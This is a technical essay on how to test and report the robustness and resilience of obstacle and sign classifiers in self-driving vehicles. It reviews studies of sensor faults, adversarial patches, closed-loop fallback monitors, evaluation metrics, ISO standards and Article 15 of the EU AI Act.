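Tian and colleagues tested mostly single faults because they consider simultaneous faults in several sensors rare. That assumption is reasonable for faults that last seconds, but less so for those that go unnoticed. If a misaligned camera and a dirty lidar window each affect 1% of driving time independently, both are present for one hour in 10,000. A fleet that drives 500,000 hours a year would drive 50 of them with both faults.

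A common cause makes overlapping faults much more likely. Suppose spray from wet roads covers the camera for 2% of driving time and the lidar for another 2%. If these were independent, both sensors would be dirty 0.04% of the time. But the spray hits both at once, so the true figure could be close to 2%, or 50 times as high. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* cites a real case from a buoy, where a low battery affected every temperature channel at once.

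The weights in the third step should therefore be based on causes rather than individual faults. The tester draws a cause, such as a flat battery, a hard bump or heavy rain, and injects all the faults that cause produces. Faults without a common cause can still overlap by chance, at rates determined by how long they last.

### Implausible mixtures and recorded faults

One objection to fault mixtures is that a tester can break any system by combining enough faults. If the combination that causes a failure could never occur, fixing the failure wastes effort and may make the system worse under the faults that do occur. Checking each image by eye, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did, removes meaningless inputs, but an image can look reasonable and still show a combination of faults that no vehicle would have.

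Recorded faults are the best source of realistic combinations. The tester can extract whole fault episodes from logs, with every channel and its timing intact, and use them in two ways. The first is to run the system on the original episode. This tests a combination that certainly happened, but there is no clean version for comparison, and the faulty sensors can't supply the true labels. The second is to estimate the sensor errors in the episode and add them to data from a clean drive. This provides the clean version and the labels, but the result depends on the estimate.

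As with drift, the team can validate the simulated faults against recorded episodes. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* suggests checking whether models rank in the same order under both. If version A of the obstacle classifier beats version B under simulated faults but loses under recorded ones, the team shouldn't use the simulation to choose between them.

A new vehicle's logs contain few faults, and even a large fleet's logs may not yet include a combination that occurs once in a million hours. The team can still test combinations that are missing from the logs, as long as the report gives a physical cause for each one. If the worst-case search finds a failure with no known cause, the team should check the logs and hazard analysis for that combination before deciding to ignore it.

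## Testing whether the whole system copes and recovers

An accuracy figure counts every frame equally, but on the road the effect of a miss depends on which frames are missed. If the invented vehicle drives at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 20² / (2 × 6), or about 33 m, to stop. If its sensors first pick up a stationary obstacle at 80 m, the classifier has 47 m to detect it. The vehicle covers that distance in 2.3 seconds, or 23 frames at ten frames a second. The classifier could miss the obstacle in half of those frames and the vehicle might still stop in time. If it misses all 23 and the next ten, the vehicle brakes a second late and hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

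A lot of software sits between the classifier and the brakes. Most vehicles have a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames. It typically adds an object after a few consecutive detections and deletes it after several consecutive misses, so isolated errors have no effect. Another sensor may detect an obstacle the classifier misses, or a fallback may slow the vehicle when the sensors disagree.

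The same software can make errors worse. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that sensor fusion and trajectory planning can amplify a perception error, and that static benchmarks rarely capture this. For instance, a tracker that bridges short gaps in detection will also keep a phantom obstacle for several frames after the classifier stops reporting it.

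Testing whether the whole system copes and recovers requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's decisions affect what its sensors receive next. The FADE simulations of Apollo were closed-loop, but the Audi trajectory tests were not.

### What to measure

A resilience test starts before the fault and continues for some time after the fault ends. It should record at least five things, shown here for an invented example in which the sun blinds the camera for five seconds.

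| Measure | How to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of the fault to the alarm or fallback | 0.4 s |
| Loss of function | Drop in accuracy, speed or braking ability | Speed falls from 20 to 10 m/s |
| Safety limit | Smallest gap to any object, against a limit set beforehand | 6 m, with a limit of 3 m |
| Time to recover | From the end of the fault to normal driving | 2 s |
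| State afterwards | Anything that still differs from before | One phantom obstacle still on the map |

Many studies reduce the episode to one number, the average performance. If Q(t) is the performance at time t and the episode lasts T seconds, then

average performance = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Q(t) dt

With separate frames, this is the mean over the frames. The idea comes from disaster engineering. Kammouh and Cimellaro, in *Machine Learning*, credit Bruneau and colleagues (2003) with the underlying model, in which a system's functionality drops immediately when a disaster occurs and returns to its initial level over a recovery period.

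Average accuracy during a fault can rank classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose classifiers A and B are normally 95% accurate. During a one-minute fault, A falls to 85% for the whole minute. B falls to 60% for five seconds and then returns to 95%, so it averages (5 × 60 + 55 × 95) / 60, or about 92%. B has the better average, but it is more dangerous if those five seconds fall during braking.

A tracker makes the difference between A and B larger. Suppose it deletes an obstacle after six misses in a row, the misses are independent, and the accuracy figures apply to frames with an obstacle. With A, the chance that the tracker deletes the obstacle at some point in the minute is about 0.6%. With B, it is about 11% in the five bad seconds alone. If B's 20 expected misses in those seconds come in a row, B misses the obstacle for two seconds, while the vehicle travels 40 m.

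So the lowest performance and its duration belong next to the average. (The "resilience score" in MSC-Bench measures retained accuracy, so it covers only the loss of function.)

The safety limit needs a continuous measure as well as a count of collisions. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with errors injected into the information that perception passes to control. Missed detections, blind regions, angular drift, phantom objects and latency all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift didn't, but it significantly reduced the smallest distance to other vehicles, which a count of collisions alone would have missed.

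### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

Researchers have published many printed patches that stop a detector from recognising a stop sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether a car would then drive past the sign. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack and detector, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then used those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% on its detector.

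The 71.2% figure is misleading even as a component result, because it is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five furthest the detector never found the clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 m, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

A different attack, on the YOLOv3 detector, hid the sign in most frames at 20 to 25 m. The attack still failed, because the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m, and a car braking hard from 30 mph needs only about 15 m to stop.

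Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter, from where a detector first finds the sign to the last point where the car can stop. RP₂ and FTE in the table are two of the published attacks.

| Attack, detector and speed | Version | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, critical distances | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2, 25 mph | Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
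| | Redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3, 30 mph | Original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| | Redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 35 mph | Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| | Redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 100% |

The redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv5 has a lower overall success rate than the original RP₂ attack on YOLOv2, but in the most dramatic cases it made the car run the stop sign every time. At 25 mph, the redesigned attack succeeded in only 10% of runs, and only after a further adjustment.

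The original attacks also caused violations in some systems. At 35 mph, braking at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m. The original FTE attack caused no violations with the harder braking, but with the gentler braking it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. A system-level pass therefore applies only to the tracker, brakes and speeds in the test.

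The zeros are also uncertain because each attack had only ten runs at each of three speeds, and 30 runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of almost 10%. They may be too optimistic as well, because the simulator dropped detections independently from frame to frame. Real misses probably last several frames in a row, which makes it easier for a tracker to lose the sign.

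### Commercial cars and their memory for signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models from leading US brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the attacks on public models and tested whether they transferred to the cars. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But one attack, whose original paper reported a transfer rate below 20%, worked every time on a commercial system.

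They found that the many failures probably happened because once one of these cars detects a sign, it remembers the sign's type and location until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes the car see a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

Suppose the car makes 20 independent attempts to detect a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides a real sign on 90% of attempts hides it throughout the approach only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A fake sign that fools the detector on 10% of attempts gets into the car's memory 88% of the time. The fake sign is therefore the bigger threat to this car, even though the hiding attack would score nine times as high in a component test.

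When Wang, Xie and colleagues included this memory in their measure of success, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from the reported 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

Attacks can work on real vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. In the simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, a printed T-shirt designed to hide a pedestrian from the detector led to collisions in about 47% of runs on average, even before they redesigned it.

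### Correcting a sensor during braking

In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) judge attacks by their effect on braking. Their Resilient Autonomous Car Framework runs on a small model car with a depth camera and a lidar. The software uses a forecast from recent readings to correct the camera's distance estimate, but only when the two sensors' readings differ by more than a threshold.

In the driving trials, an adversarial patch covered the stop sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds while the car should have been braking. A stop counted as successful only if the car braked within a set stopping distance of 0.60 m, so late braking was a failure even if the car eventually stopped.

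| Setting | Successful stops | Average braking latency, successful stops only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 s |
| Attack, no correction | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Attack, with correction | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

The correction clearly helped, but the latency column makes it look better than it was. The 0.19 s is almost normal because it leaves out the six stops that failed. Any average recovery time has this problem if some runs never recover. One fix is to count failures as infinitely long and report the median, which is then "never" for the uncorrected car. (The number of stops is also slightly uncertain, because the paper describes ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20 per setting.)

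Tsai and colleagues also varied how long the attack lasted. Without the correction, attacks succeeded half the time at 0.5 seconds, 90% of the time at one second, and every time at three seconds. With the correction, the remaining failures came mainly from three-second attacks. A forecast gets worse the longer it replaces a sensor, so the longest fault a system can handle is worth reporting for any fallback of this kind.

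Patches covering 30% or 60% of the sign never prevented a stop, so the main trials used patches covering at least 90%. A patch that large would hide the sign from a human driver too, so the trials test how the car copes with missing information more than they test the detector's robustness, which is reasonable for a resilience test.

### Taking control and handing it back

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that can switch control of a car from its driving software to a simpler, more cautious program. The monitor predicts the movements of the car and nearby road users three seconds ahead and checks for collisions and missed stop signals. It also checks whether the car has stalled. If enough recent checks find a hazard, the cautious program takes over. The original software regains control only after a run of clear checks, 20 in the main setting.

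Adding ARGUS to three driving systems in the CARLA simulator prevented 64% of violations on average and raised the share of 220 short routes completed without a violation from 14–17% to 33–40%. The headline 150% improvement in driving score is less impressive because it averages a 54% gain on the short routes with a 247% gain on 20 longer ones, where scores started close to zero. One system's score there rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no system completed a long route without a violation, with or without ARGUS.

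The monitor caught 94% of the situations that required a takeover, but 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. In a smaller test on ten routes, the monitor caught every hazard when a single warning triggered a takeover, but 70% of takeovers were unnecessary. Requiring eight warnings in ten checks reduced that to 40%, but the monitor then missed half the hazards. A false alarm can cause an accident if it makes the car brake for no reason, so a test of a fallback needs fault-free drives as well as faulty ones.

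On recovery, Wang, Lu and colleagues report that switching control takes negligible time. That covers only the software switch, and a passenger would care more about how long the car takes to drive normally again. The researchers also place sensor faults outside the scope of ARGUS. ARGUS perceives the road through camera images, so a fault that stops the cameras from working could disable the driving software and its monitor at the same time.

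### A monitor that needs the clean image

Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter driving model, writes a short explanation for each path it plans. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a change in the explanation could warn of a bad path. They ran the model on clean and perturbed versions of 1,996 driving scenarios. Their experimental monitor raised an alarm if the explanation changed at all. They counted a path as unsafe if it differed by more than 5 m from the path planned for the clean version. Recall is the share of unsafe paths that triggered an alarm.

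| Gaussian noise, σ | Average path error | Unsafe paths | Recall | False alarms among safe paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| 30 | 2.07 m | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 2.16 m | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

Recall fell to 63.3% under the most severe noise, which left about a quarter of all scenarios with an unsafe path and no alarm. Most of the drop occurred by σ = 30. Above that level, recall hardly changed but false alarms kept rising.

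The average error is a poor guide here because it rose by only 0.30 m from the clean value of 2.00 m, while most paths changed by more than the 5 m threshold. However, that threshold is lower than it sounds, because the paper's formula combines the differences at all 64 predicted positions into a single length. A shift of about 0.6 m at every position is enough to reach 5 m, so many of the "unsafe" paths may have been drivable.

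No vehicle could use this monitor as it stands, because it needs the clean image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing explanations from successive frames instead. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per frame. The test was open-loop, so nobody knows whether an alarm would have come early enough to prevent a collision.

### Attacks on a moving robot

A test on real hardware is not necessarily a resilience test. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked a small robot that uses a camera to steer along a track. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. Steering deviation is the difference from the normal steering command.

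| Attack | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| Noise added to the image | 0.20 | 1% |
| FGSM | 0.27 | 21% |
| PGD | 0.42 | 69% |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | 75% |
| Replaced steering command | 0.72 | 0.3% |

The robot computed the PGD attack on its own processor, which made each frame take about 35 times as long. Its steering error therefore reflects both the altered images and the slower processing. The attack was also weak for its budget, and closer to random noise than to a proper PGD attack. It took ten steps of 0.01 within a budget of 1, so the gradient could move each value by at most a tenth of the budget, and most of the perturbation came from the random starting point.

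Dropped frames hardly changed the steering commands, but normal commands can still arrive too late. If the camera goes from 30 frames a second to 7.5, a car at 20 m/s travels 2.7 m between frames instead of 0.7 m. The attack would seem almost harmless if judged only by steering deviation.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are proxies and don't cover lane departures, collisions or recovery. Each run ended with the attack, so the researchers couldn't measure recovery. Ten more seconds of driving after each attack would have let them do so.

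### Recovery through retraining

Software engineers sometimes use "resilience" for recovery on a much longer timescale. In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) exposed an image-recognition model to two adversarial attacks and then retrained it repeatedly. They fitted statistical models to the errors during this process. A regression with interactions between its explanatory variables best tracked and predicted how performance fell and recovered.

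The curve has the same shape as the one for a camera fault, but here engineers restore the accuracy by retraining the classifier. The curve is useful for planning, for instance to estimate how many more rounds of retraining a classifier needs before release, but it is not evidence that a vehicle can survive the next five seconds. A manufacturer might restore a classifier's accuracy within a week of discovering an attack, but every car using it would remain vulnerable until the update arrived.

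In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat retraining as a repair. They measure recoverability by the time to detect a failure, the time to repair it and whether the system can return to an earlier safe state. These measures work on both timescales if the report gives the unit of time and states who or what made the repair. Pan, Hong and Xie also point out that a changed model needs new evidence, so the retrained classifier has to go through the vehicle tests again.

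### Running the closed-loop test

The invented team needs a simulator or a closed track, and the software that will run in the vehicle, including its tracker and fallback. The timing of the fault deserves as much attention as its size. At 20 m/s, a two-second fault that begins when the obstacle is 150 m away is over before the obstacle comes into view at 80 m. The same fault beginning at 80 m uses up almost the whole time available for detection. A test plan can vary the timing systematically:

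```
for distance in [150, 120, 100, 80, 60, 40, 20]:  # obstacle distance at onset, m
    for duration in [0.5, 1, 2, 5]:             # seconds
        for seed in seeds:
            clean  = drive(scenario, seed)
            faulty = drive(scenario, seed, fault, distance, duration)
            # both drives continue for 30 s after the fault would have ended
            record alarm time, lowest performance, smallest gap,
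                   recovery time or "never", differences from clean at the end
```

As in FADE, comparison with the clean drive shows which problems the fault caused. The clean drive is also the baseline for judging recovery, because "normal" at the end of the drive may mean a different speed or lane from the start. The team should set the safety limit and define recovery before it sees any results.

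Some scenarios should bring a second obstacle into view shortly after the fault ends. Without one, a vehicle that stops safely but fails to switch its camera back on would pass the test.

### The case for component tests

Component tests can overstate or understate the risk to the whole vehicle, but the main reason to keep them is that they are faster than vehicle tests. Wang, Lu and colleagues needed at least five days to run one driving system through 240 simulated routes, whereas the invented team's FGSM test takes an afternoon.

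A component test also finds weaknesses that the rest of the system masks. If the tracker compensates for a fragile classifier, the vehicle passes, but with less margin. The next update might shorten the tracker's memory, or dirt on the lidar might remove the other source of information. Finding the weakness early gives the team time to fix the classifier before the system has to rely on it. When a vehicle fails a closed-loop test, component results also help locate the cause.

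Classifier test results are much more informative when the tester sorts them by situation. The overall success rates of the stop-sign attacks poorly predicted what the car would do, but the rates at the critical distances explained most of its behavior. The invented team could likewise group its FGSM failures by speed and distance to the obstacle. If most come from obstacles 33 to 80 m away, where the vehicle still has time to stop, those are the first scenarios to run in the simulator.

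## Reporting the results and judging a report

A figure such as "91% under FGSM" can mean very different things depending on settings that readers know only if the report states them. A set of studies from 2025 and 2026 shows which details reports omit, but the studies were hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens.

No review appears to have counted how many papers use FGSM or Gaussian noise as their only robustness test. Among the nearest reviews, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that 32 of the 61 datasets in its field appear in only one study, which makes results hard to compare. Another, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), narrowed 1,125 candidate papers to 19 that met all its criteria, one of which was that a paper judge attacks by failures of the whole system.

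### A drone classifier with a 75% threshold

Aung, Muralles and Stein (2025), in *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics*, trained a network to recognise quadcopters, fixed-wing drones and helicopters by how they move. They simulated 1,000 ten-second flights of each type and tested the network on 300 flights it had not seen. They added Gaussian noise to the recorded motion and its rates of change, and treated 75% accuracy as the threshold for reliable performance. The last three columns give the share of each type that the network recognised.

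| Noise on motion / rates | Accuracy | Quadcopters | Fixed-wing | Helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 3% / 5% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 5% / 10% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| 10% / 15% | 77% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| 15% / 20% | 60% | 100% | 53% | 27% |

Accuracy stayed above 75% up to the fourth row, and Aung and colleagues conclude that the classifier "can still be considered robust". But in that row it misclassified 70 of the 101 helicopters, nearly all as quadcopters, so it no longer worked for anyone who needs to recognise helicopters.

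They give no reason for choosing 75%, which is a low threshold for this test set. A classifier that called every helicopter a quadcopter and made no other mistakes would score 66%. The 300 flights are also too few to show that the true accuracy is above 75%, since the 95% confidence interval around 77% runs from about 72% to 81%.

The noise levels are also hard to interpret. The motion data mix metres, metres per second and radians, and "10%" could refer to each variable's range, its standard deviation or its current value. Aung and colleagues don't say how many times they drew the noise, so readers can't tell how much the results would change with another draw. To their credit, they published the results by class, which let readers see the problem that the accuracy column alone would have hidden.

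### How accuracy can hide missed obstacles

The invented report has only an accuracy column. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 test inputs contain an obstacle, and the classifier gives these answers:

| Input | Clean: "obstacle" | Clean: "clear" | Noise: "obstacle" | Noise: "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with an obstacle | 960 | 40 | 760 | 240 |
| 9,000 without | 360 | 8,640 | 260 | 8,740 |

Accuracy falls from 96% to 95%, as in the report, while missed obstacles rise from 40 to 240. False alarms fall by 100, which offsets half of that increase in the accuracy figure. Precision, the share of "obstacle" answers that are right, improves from 73% to 75%. Under FGSM, the classifier made 900 errors, so it could have missed as many as 900 of the 1,000 obstacles.

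Precision also depends on how common the dangerous cases are. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe their alarm for unsafe driving paths as reliable when it sounds, because its precision was at least 0.79 in every condition. But under the heaviest noise, about 71% of the paths counted as unsafe, so even a poor alarm would often have been right when it sounded. If only 1% of paths were unsafe, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 2%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj published both rates, so readers can redo this calculation for their own conditions.

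### Justifying a threshold

Awadid and Robert start from a requirement that sets the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour at a given perturbation intensity. A useful requirement for the obstacle detector would limit missed obstacles to what the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

Suppose the tracker drops an obstacle after six misses in a row, and the safety analysis allows this in at most 1 approach in 10,000. At 20 m/s, the classifier has 23 frames to detect the obstacle, and a run of six misses can start at any of the first 18. If misses are independent and occur at rate m, the chance of such a run is at most 18m⁶, which is below 1 in 10,000 for miss rates up to about 13%.

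The clean miss rate of 4% is well below this limit, but the 24% rate under noise exceeds it. At 24%, the tracker would drop the obstacle in about 0.3% of approaches, almost thirty times the allowance. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the limit should be stricter than 13% or apply to runs of misses.

If a model only just fails, Awadid and Robert's procedure allows the tester to reduce the perturbation until the model passes. This is a sensible way to find where failures begin, but the report should still record that the model failed the original requirement. Otherwise, a model that missed the threshold could be reported as passing.

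### The Robustness Index

In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey reduce a whole curve of accuracy against ε to one number, the Robustness Index:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

This index is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to ε_max. It is better than reporting a single ε, but very different curves can have the same average. Suppose classifier A falls steadily from 95% at ε = 0 to 35% at ε = 0.3, while classifier B stays at 95% up to ε = 0.2 and then drops to 5%. Both have an index of 0.65. At ε = 0.05, B is ahead by 95% to 85%, and at ε = 0.25, A is ahead by 45% to 5%. The curve takes up little space, so there is seldom a reason to leave it out.

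The index can also make a broken test look like a good result. After adversarial training, the intrusion detector had a clean accuracy of 0.73 but an index of 0.92 under PGD. An accuracy curve that starts at 0.73 can't average 0.92 unless it rises well above its starting point, so either the attack made the detector much more accurate or the calculation was wrong.

Rajhans and Khawarey's settings suggest that PGD did less damage than FGSM in their tests because its steps were too small and too few to use the larger budgets. Ten steps of 0.01 can't move a feature more than 0.10 from where it starts, while FGSM moved each feature by the full budget, which went up to 0.30. If PGD started from the clean input, seven of the ten budgets they tested produced the same PGD attack. This is a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, which is that the projection step kept PGD's changes small.

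Finally, they averaged over three random seeds but don't report the spread, so readers can't judge how much of a difference between two models is chance. The phishing detector's index under PGD, for example, is 0.76 in one comparison and 0.72 in another.

### Attack settings

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, wrote their study for teaching, and it is a good model for reporting. They attacked a small network that classifies MNIST digits with 98.63% accuracy:

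| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

A tester who stopped at ε = 0.02 would have concluded that FGSM was as strong as PGD, but at ε = 0.15 the classifier got barely half as many digits right under PGD as under FGSM.

Hummel and colleagues state the number of steps (20), the step size (0.01), the random start and the seed. They repeated PGD at ε = 0.15 from five random starts, and accuracy ranged from 32.36% to 32.54%. This range reflects only the choice of starting point. Sampling 10,000 test images adds an uncertainty of about 0.9 points either way, and a newly trained network might differ by more.

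A small spread doesn't show that the attack is strong, either. Twenty steps of 0.01 total only 0.20, less than the 2ε (here 0.30) that PGD needs, so more steps would probably reduce the 32.47%. Readers can work this out only because the paper gives the settings.

Other studies leave more to guesswork:

- *FortiNIDS*, a study of network-intrusion detectors, fixes its PGD settings for comparability "rather than to maximize attack success". That is reasonable for comparing detectors under one disturbance, but the results then say little about the worst case. It also lists both a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01 for FGSM, which takes only one step, so the size of the perturbation is unclear.
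- *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) describes FGSM as adding a scaled version of the gradient, not its sign, so code that followed the description literally would run a different attack.
- *SECURE* (2026), on predicting collisions from video, adds Gaussian noise to the numerical features that represent each frame. Noise added there has no direct equivalent in the camera image, so nobody can compare its σ with a real camera's noise.

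Published code and trained models resolve most of these doubts. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defences of 2018 as attacking them.

Readers should also check the figures for competing methods. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows that fixing one line of code was enough to break a defence called Sabre. Sabre's original evaluation gave adversarial training, a competing method, an accuracy of 30% at ε = 0.3, when the correct figure was above 90%. It also found that Sabre had higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM.

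### Scores that turn into verdicts

An unexplained pass does more damage when it contributes to a decision. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade gives medical prediction models a Security Posture Score out of 100. FGSM makes up 35% of the score, and privacy, calibration and another attack make up the rest. A model that scores 80 or more receives the verdict "PRODUCTION".

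One breast-cancer model scored 90.41, helped by a perfect FGSM result. The model's decision trees have no useful gradient, so the attack took its directions from a separate logistic regression. Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't show whether the model is robust or the borrowed directions were no better than noise. If the true FGSM component were below about 0.70 instead of 1.0, the model would lose its "PRODUCTION" verdict. A report that combines scores should therefore let an inconclusive test block the verdict, not count it as a pass.

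### Standards

ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. In its introduction, ISO (2023) states that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness but is not enough to prove it.

Part 3 will cover statistical tests, including the two in the invented report. ISO (2025) circulated a draft in December 2025, and voting by its members closed in April 2026. ISO still listed Part 3 as under development in June 2026, so its requirements could change.

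The draft requires developers to set a threshold before the test and justify it. They must test perturbations separately where possible and in meaningful combinations, then repeat the assessment on data from actual use. They should recheck robustness if the vehicle's hardware runs the network with different numerical precision. Nothing in the invented report indicates that the team did any of this.

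The draft sets very few requirements for attack strength. It lists FGSM and PGD as methods testers can use, but doesn't require them to check that the attack works. A system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. With a threshold of six points, the invented team would pass with its five-point drop under FGSM, and a weaker attack would make passing easier.

Two documents deal specifically with road vehicles. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system missing an obstacle in low sun. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Component faults and cyberattacks fall under other standards, so no single standard covers everything in the invented report. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends this safety work to AI components and calls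 for an argument, backed by evidence, that they are safe enough. Neither document sets a value for ε, σ or accuracy, because acceptable values depend on the vehicle.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which *Auto-ART* (2026) calls authoritative, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, among other things. Under this taxonomy, FGSM and PGD are evasion attacks because they alter inputs to a trained model. The taxonomy is useful for writing a threat model, but it doesn't set a passing score.

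### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans, and must have suitable protection against attacks such as adversarial examples.

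The article doesn't name a test, a budget or a threshold. It uses "resilient" to mean resisting errors and attacks, which engineers would often call robustness, so a legal claim of resilience needs a definition too. *Auto-ART* cites an analysis that examined how the article's terms relate to machine-learning terms and found legal problems for the people writing the standards.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and in force three days later (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards first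 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to ordinary cars, which remain under vehicle-approval law. The Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under that law.

### A reporting template

The entries below are invented, but they show the level of detail a reader needs.

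| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.2, with the exact weights and numerical precision used in the vehicle. No noise or attack examples in training |
| Test data | 10,000 frames from 400 drives, none used in training. 1,000 frames contain an obstacle |
| Threat model | Attacker knows the model and can alter radar readings slightly. Goal: hide an obstacle |
| Budget | Range ±0.2 m, bearing ±0.005 rad, flags unchanged. Applied to raw readings |
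| Attacks | FGSM. PGD with margin loss, 100 steps of ε/10, 20 random starts. One gradient-free attack, 100,000 queries per input |
| Attack checks | Results of doubling the steps, raising ε and planting failures |
| Noise | Range σ = 0.1 m, measured on the vehicle. 100 independent draws per frame, seed 7 |
| Results | Missed obstacles and false alarms for each test, by distance. Accuracy curves. Worst attack on each input |
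| Uncertainty | 95% intervals, calculated by resampling whole drives. Spread over three training runs |
| Threshold | At most 10% of obstacles missed between 33 and 80 m. Set before testing, with the calculation attached |
| Not tested | Drift, stuck sensors, combined faults, behaviour of the whole vehicle |
| Files | Code, weights and every failing input |

If a supplier can't publish its weights, it can still give them to an independent tester.

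### The strongest claim each test supports

| Test | Strongest sentence it can support |
|---|---|
| FGSM only | "Robust accuracy at this ε is at most 90%." |
| Several strong attacks that pass their checks | "Robust accuracy at this ε is at most 60%, and a serious search found no further failures." |
| Formal proof | "No perturbation within this budget changes the answer on these inputs." |
| Randomised smoothing | "With 99.9% confidence for each input, no perturbation below this length changes the smoothed classifier's answer." |
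| Independent Gaussian noise | "Average accuracy is 95% under independent random errors of this size." |
| Simulated drift, frames in order | "The system misses 3% of obstacles under this drift model, with these parameters." |
| Replay of recorded faults | "The system gave correct outputs in 48 of these 50 recorded episodes." |
| Fault combinations | "The system met its limit for these combinations at these severities." |
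| Closed-loop test with recovery | "In these scenarios, the vehicle stayed within its safety limit and returned to normal driving within 5 seconds." |

The numbers are placeholders. Each sentence also needs its uncertainty and the conditions of the test.

### Rewriting the invented report

The invented team wrote that its classifier is resilient. Its results support something closer to this:

> The classifier was correct on 96% of 10,000 stored inputs. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.05, it was correct on 91%, so its robust accuracy at that ε is at most 91%. With one independent draw of Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) added to each reading, it was correct on 95%. The team has not tested stronger attacks, sensor drift, combined faults or the behaviour of the vehicle.

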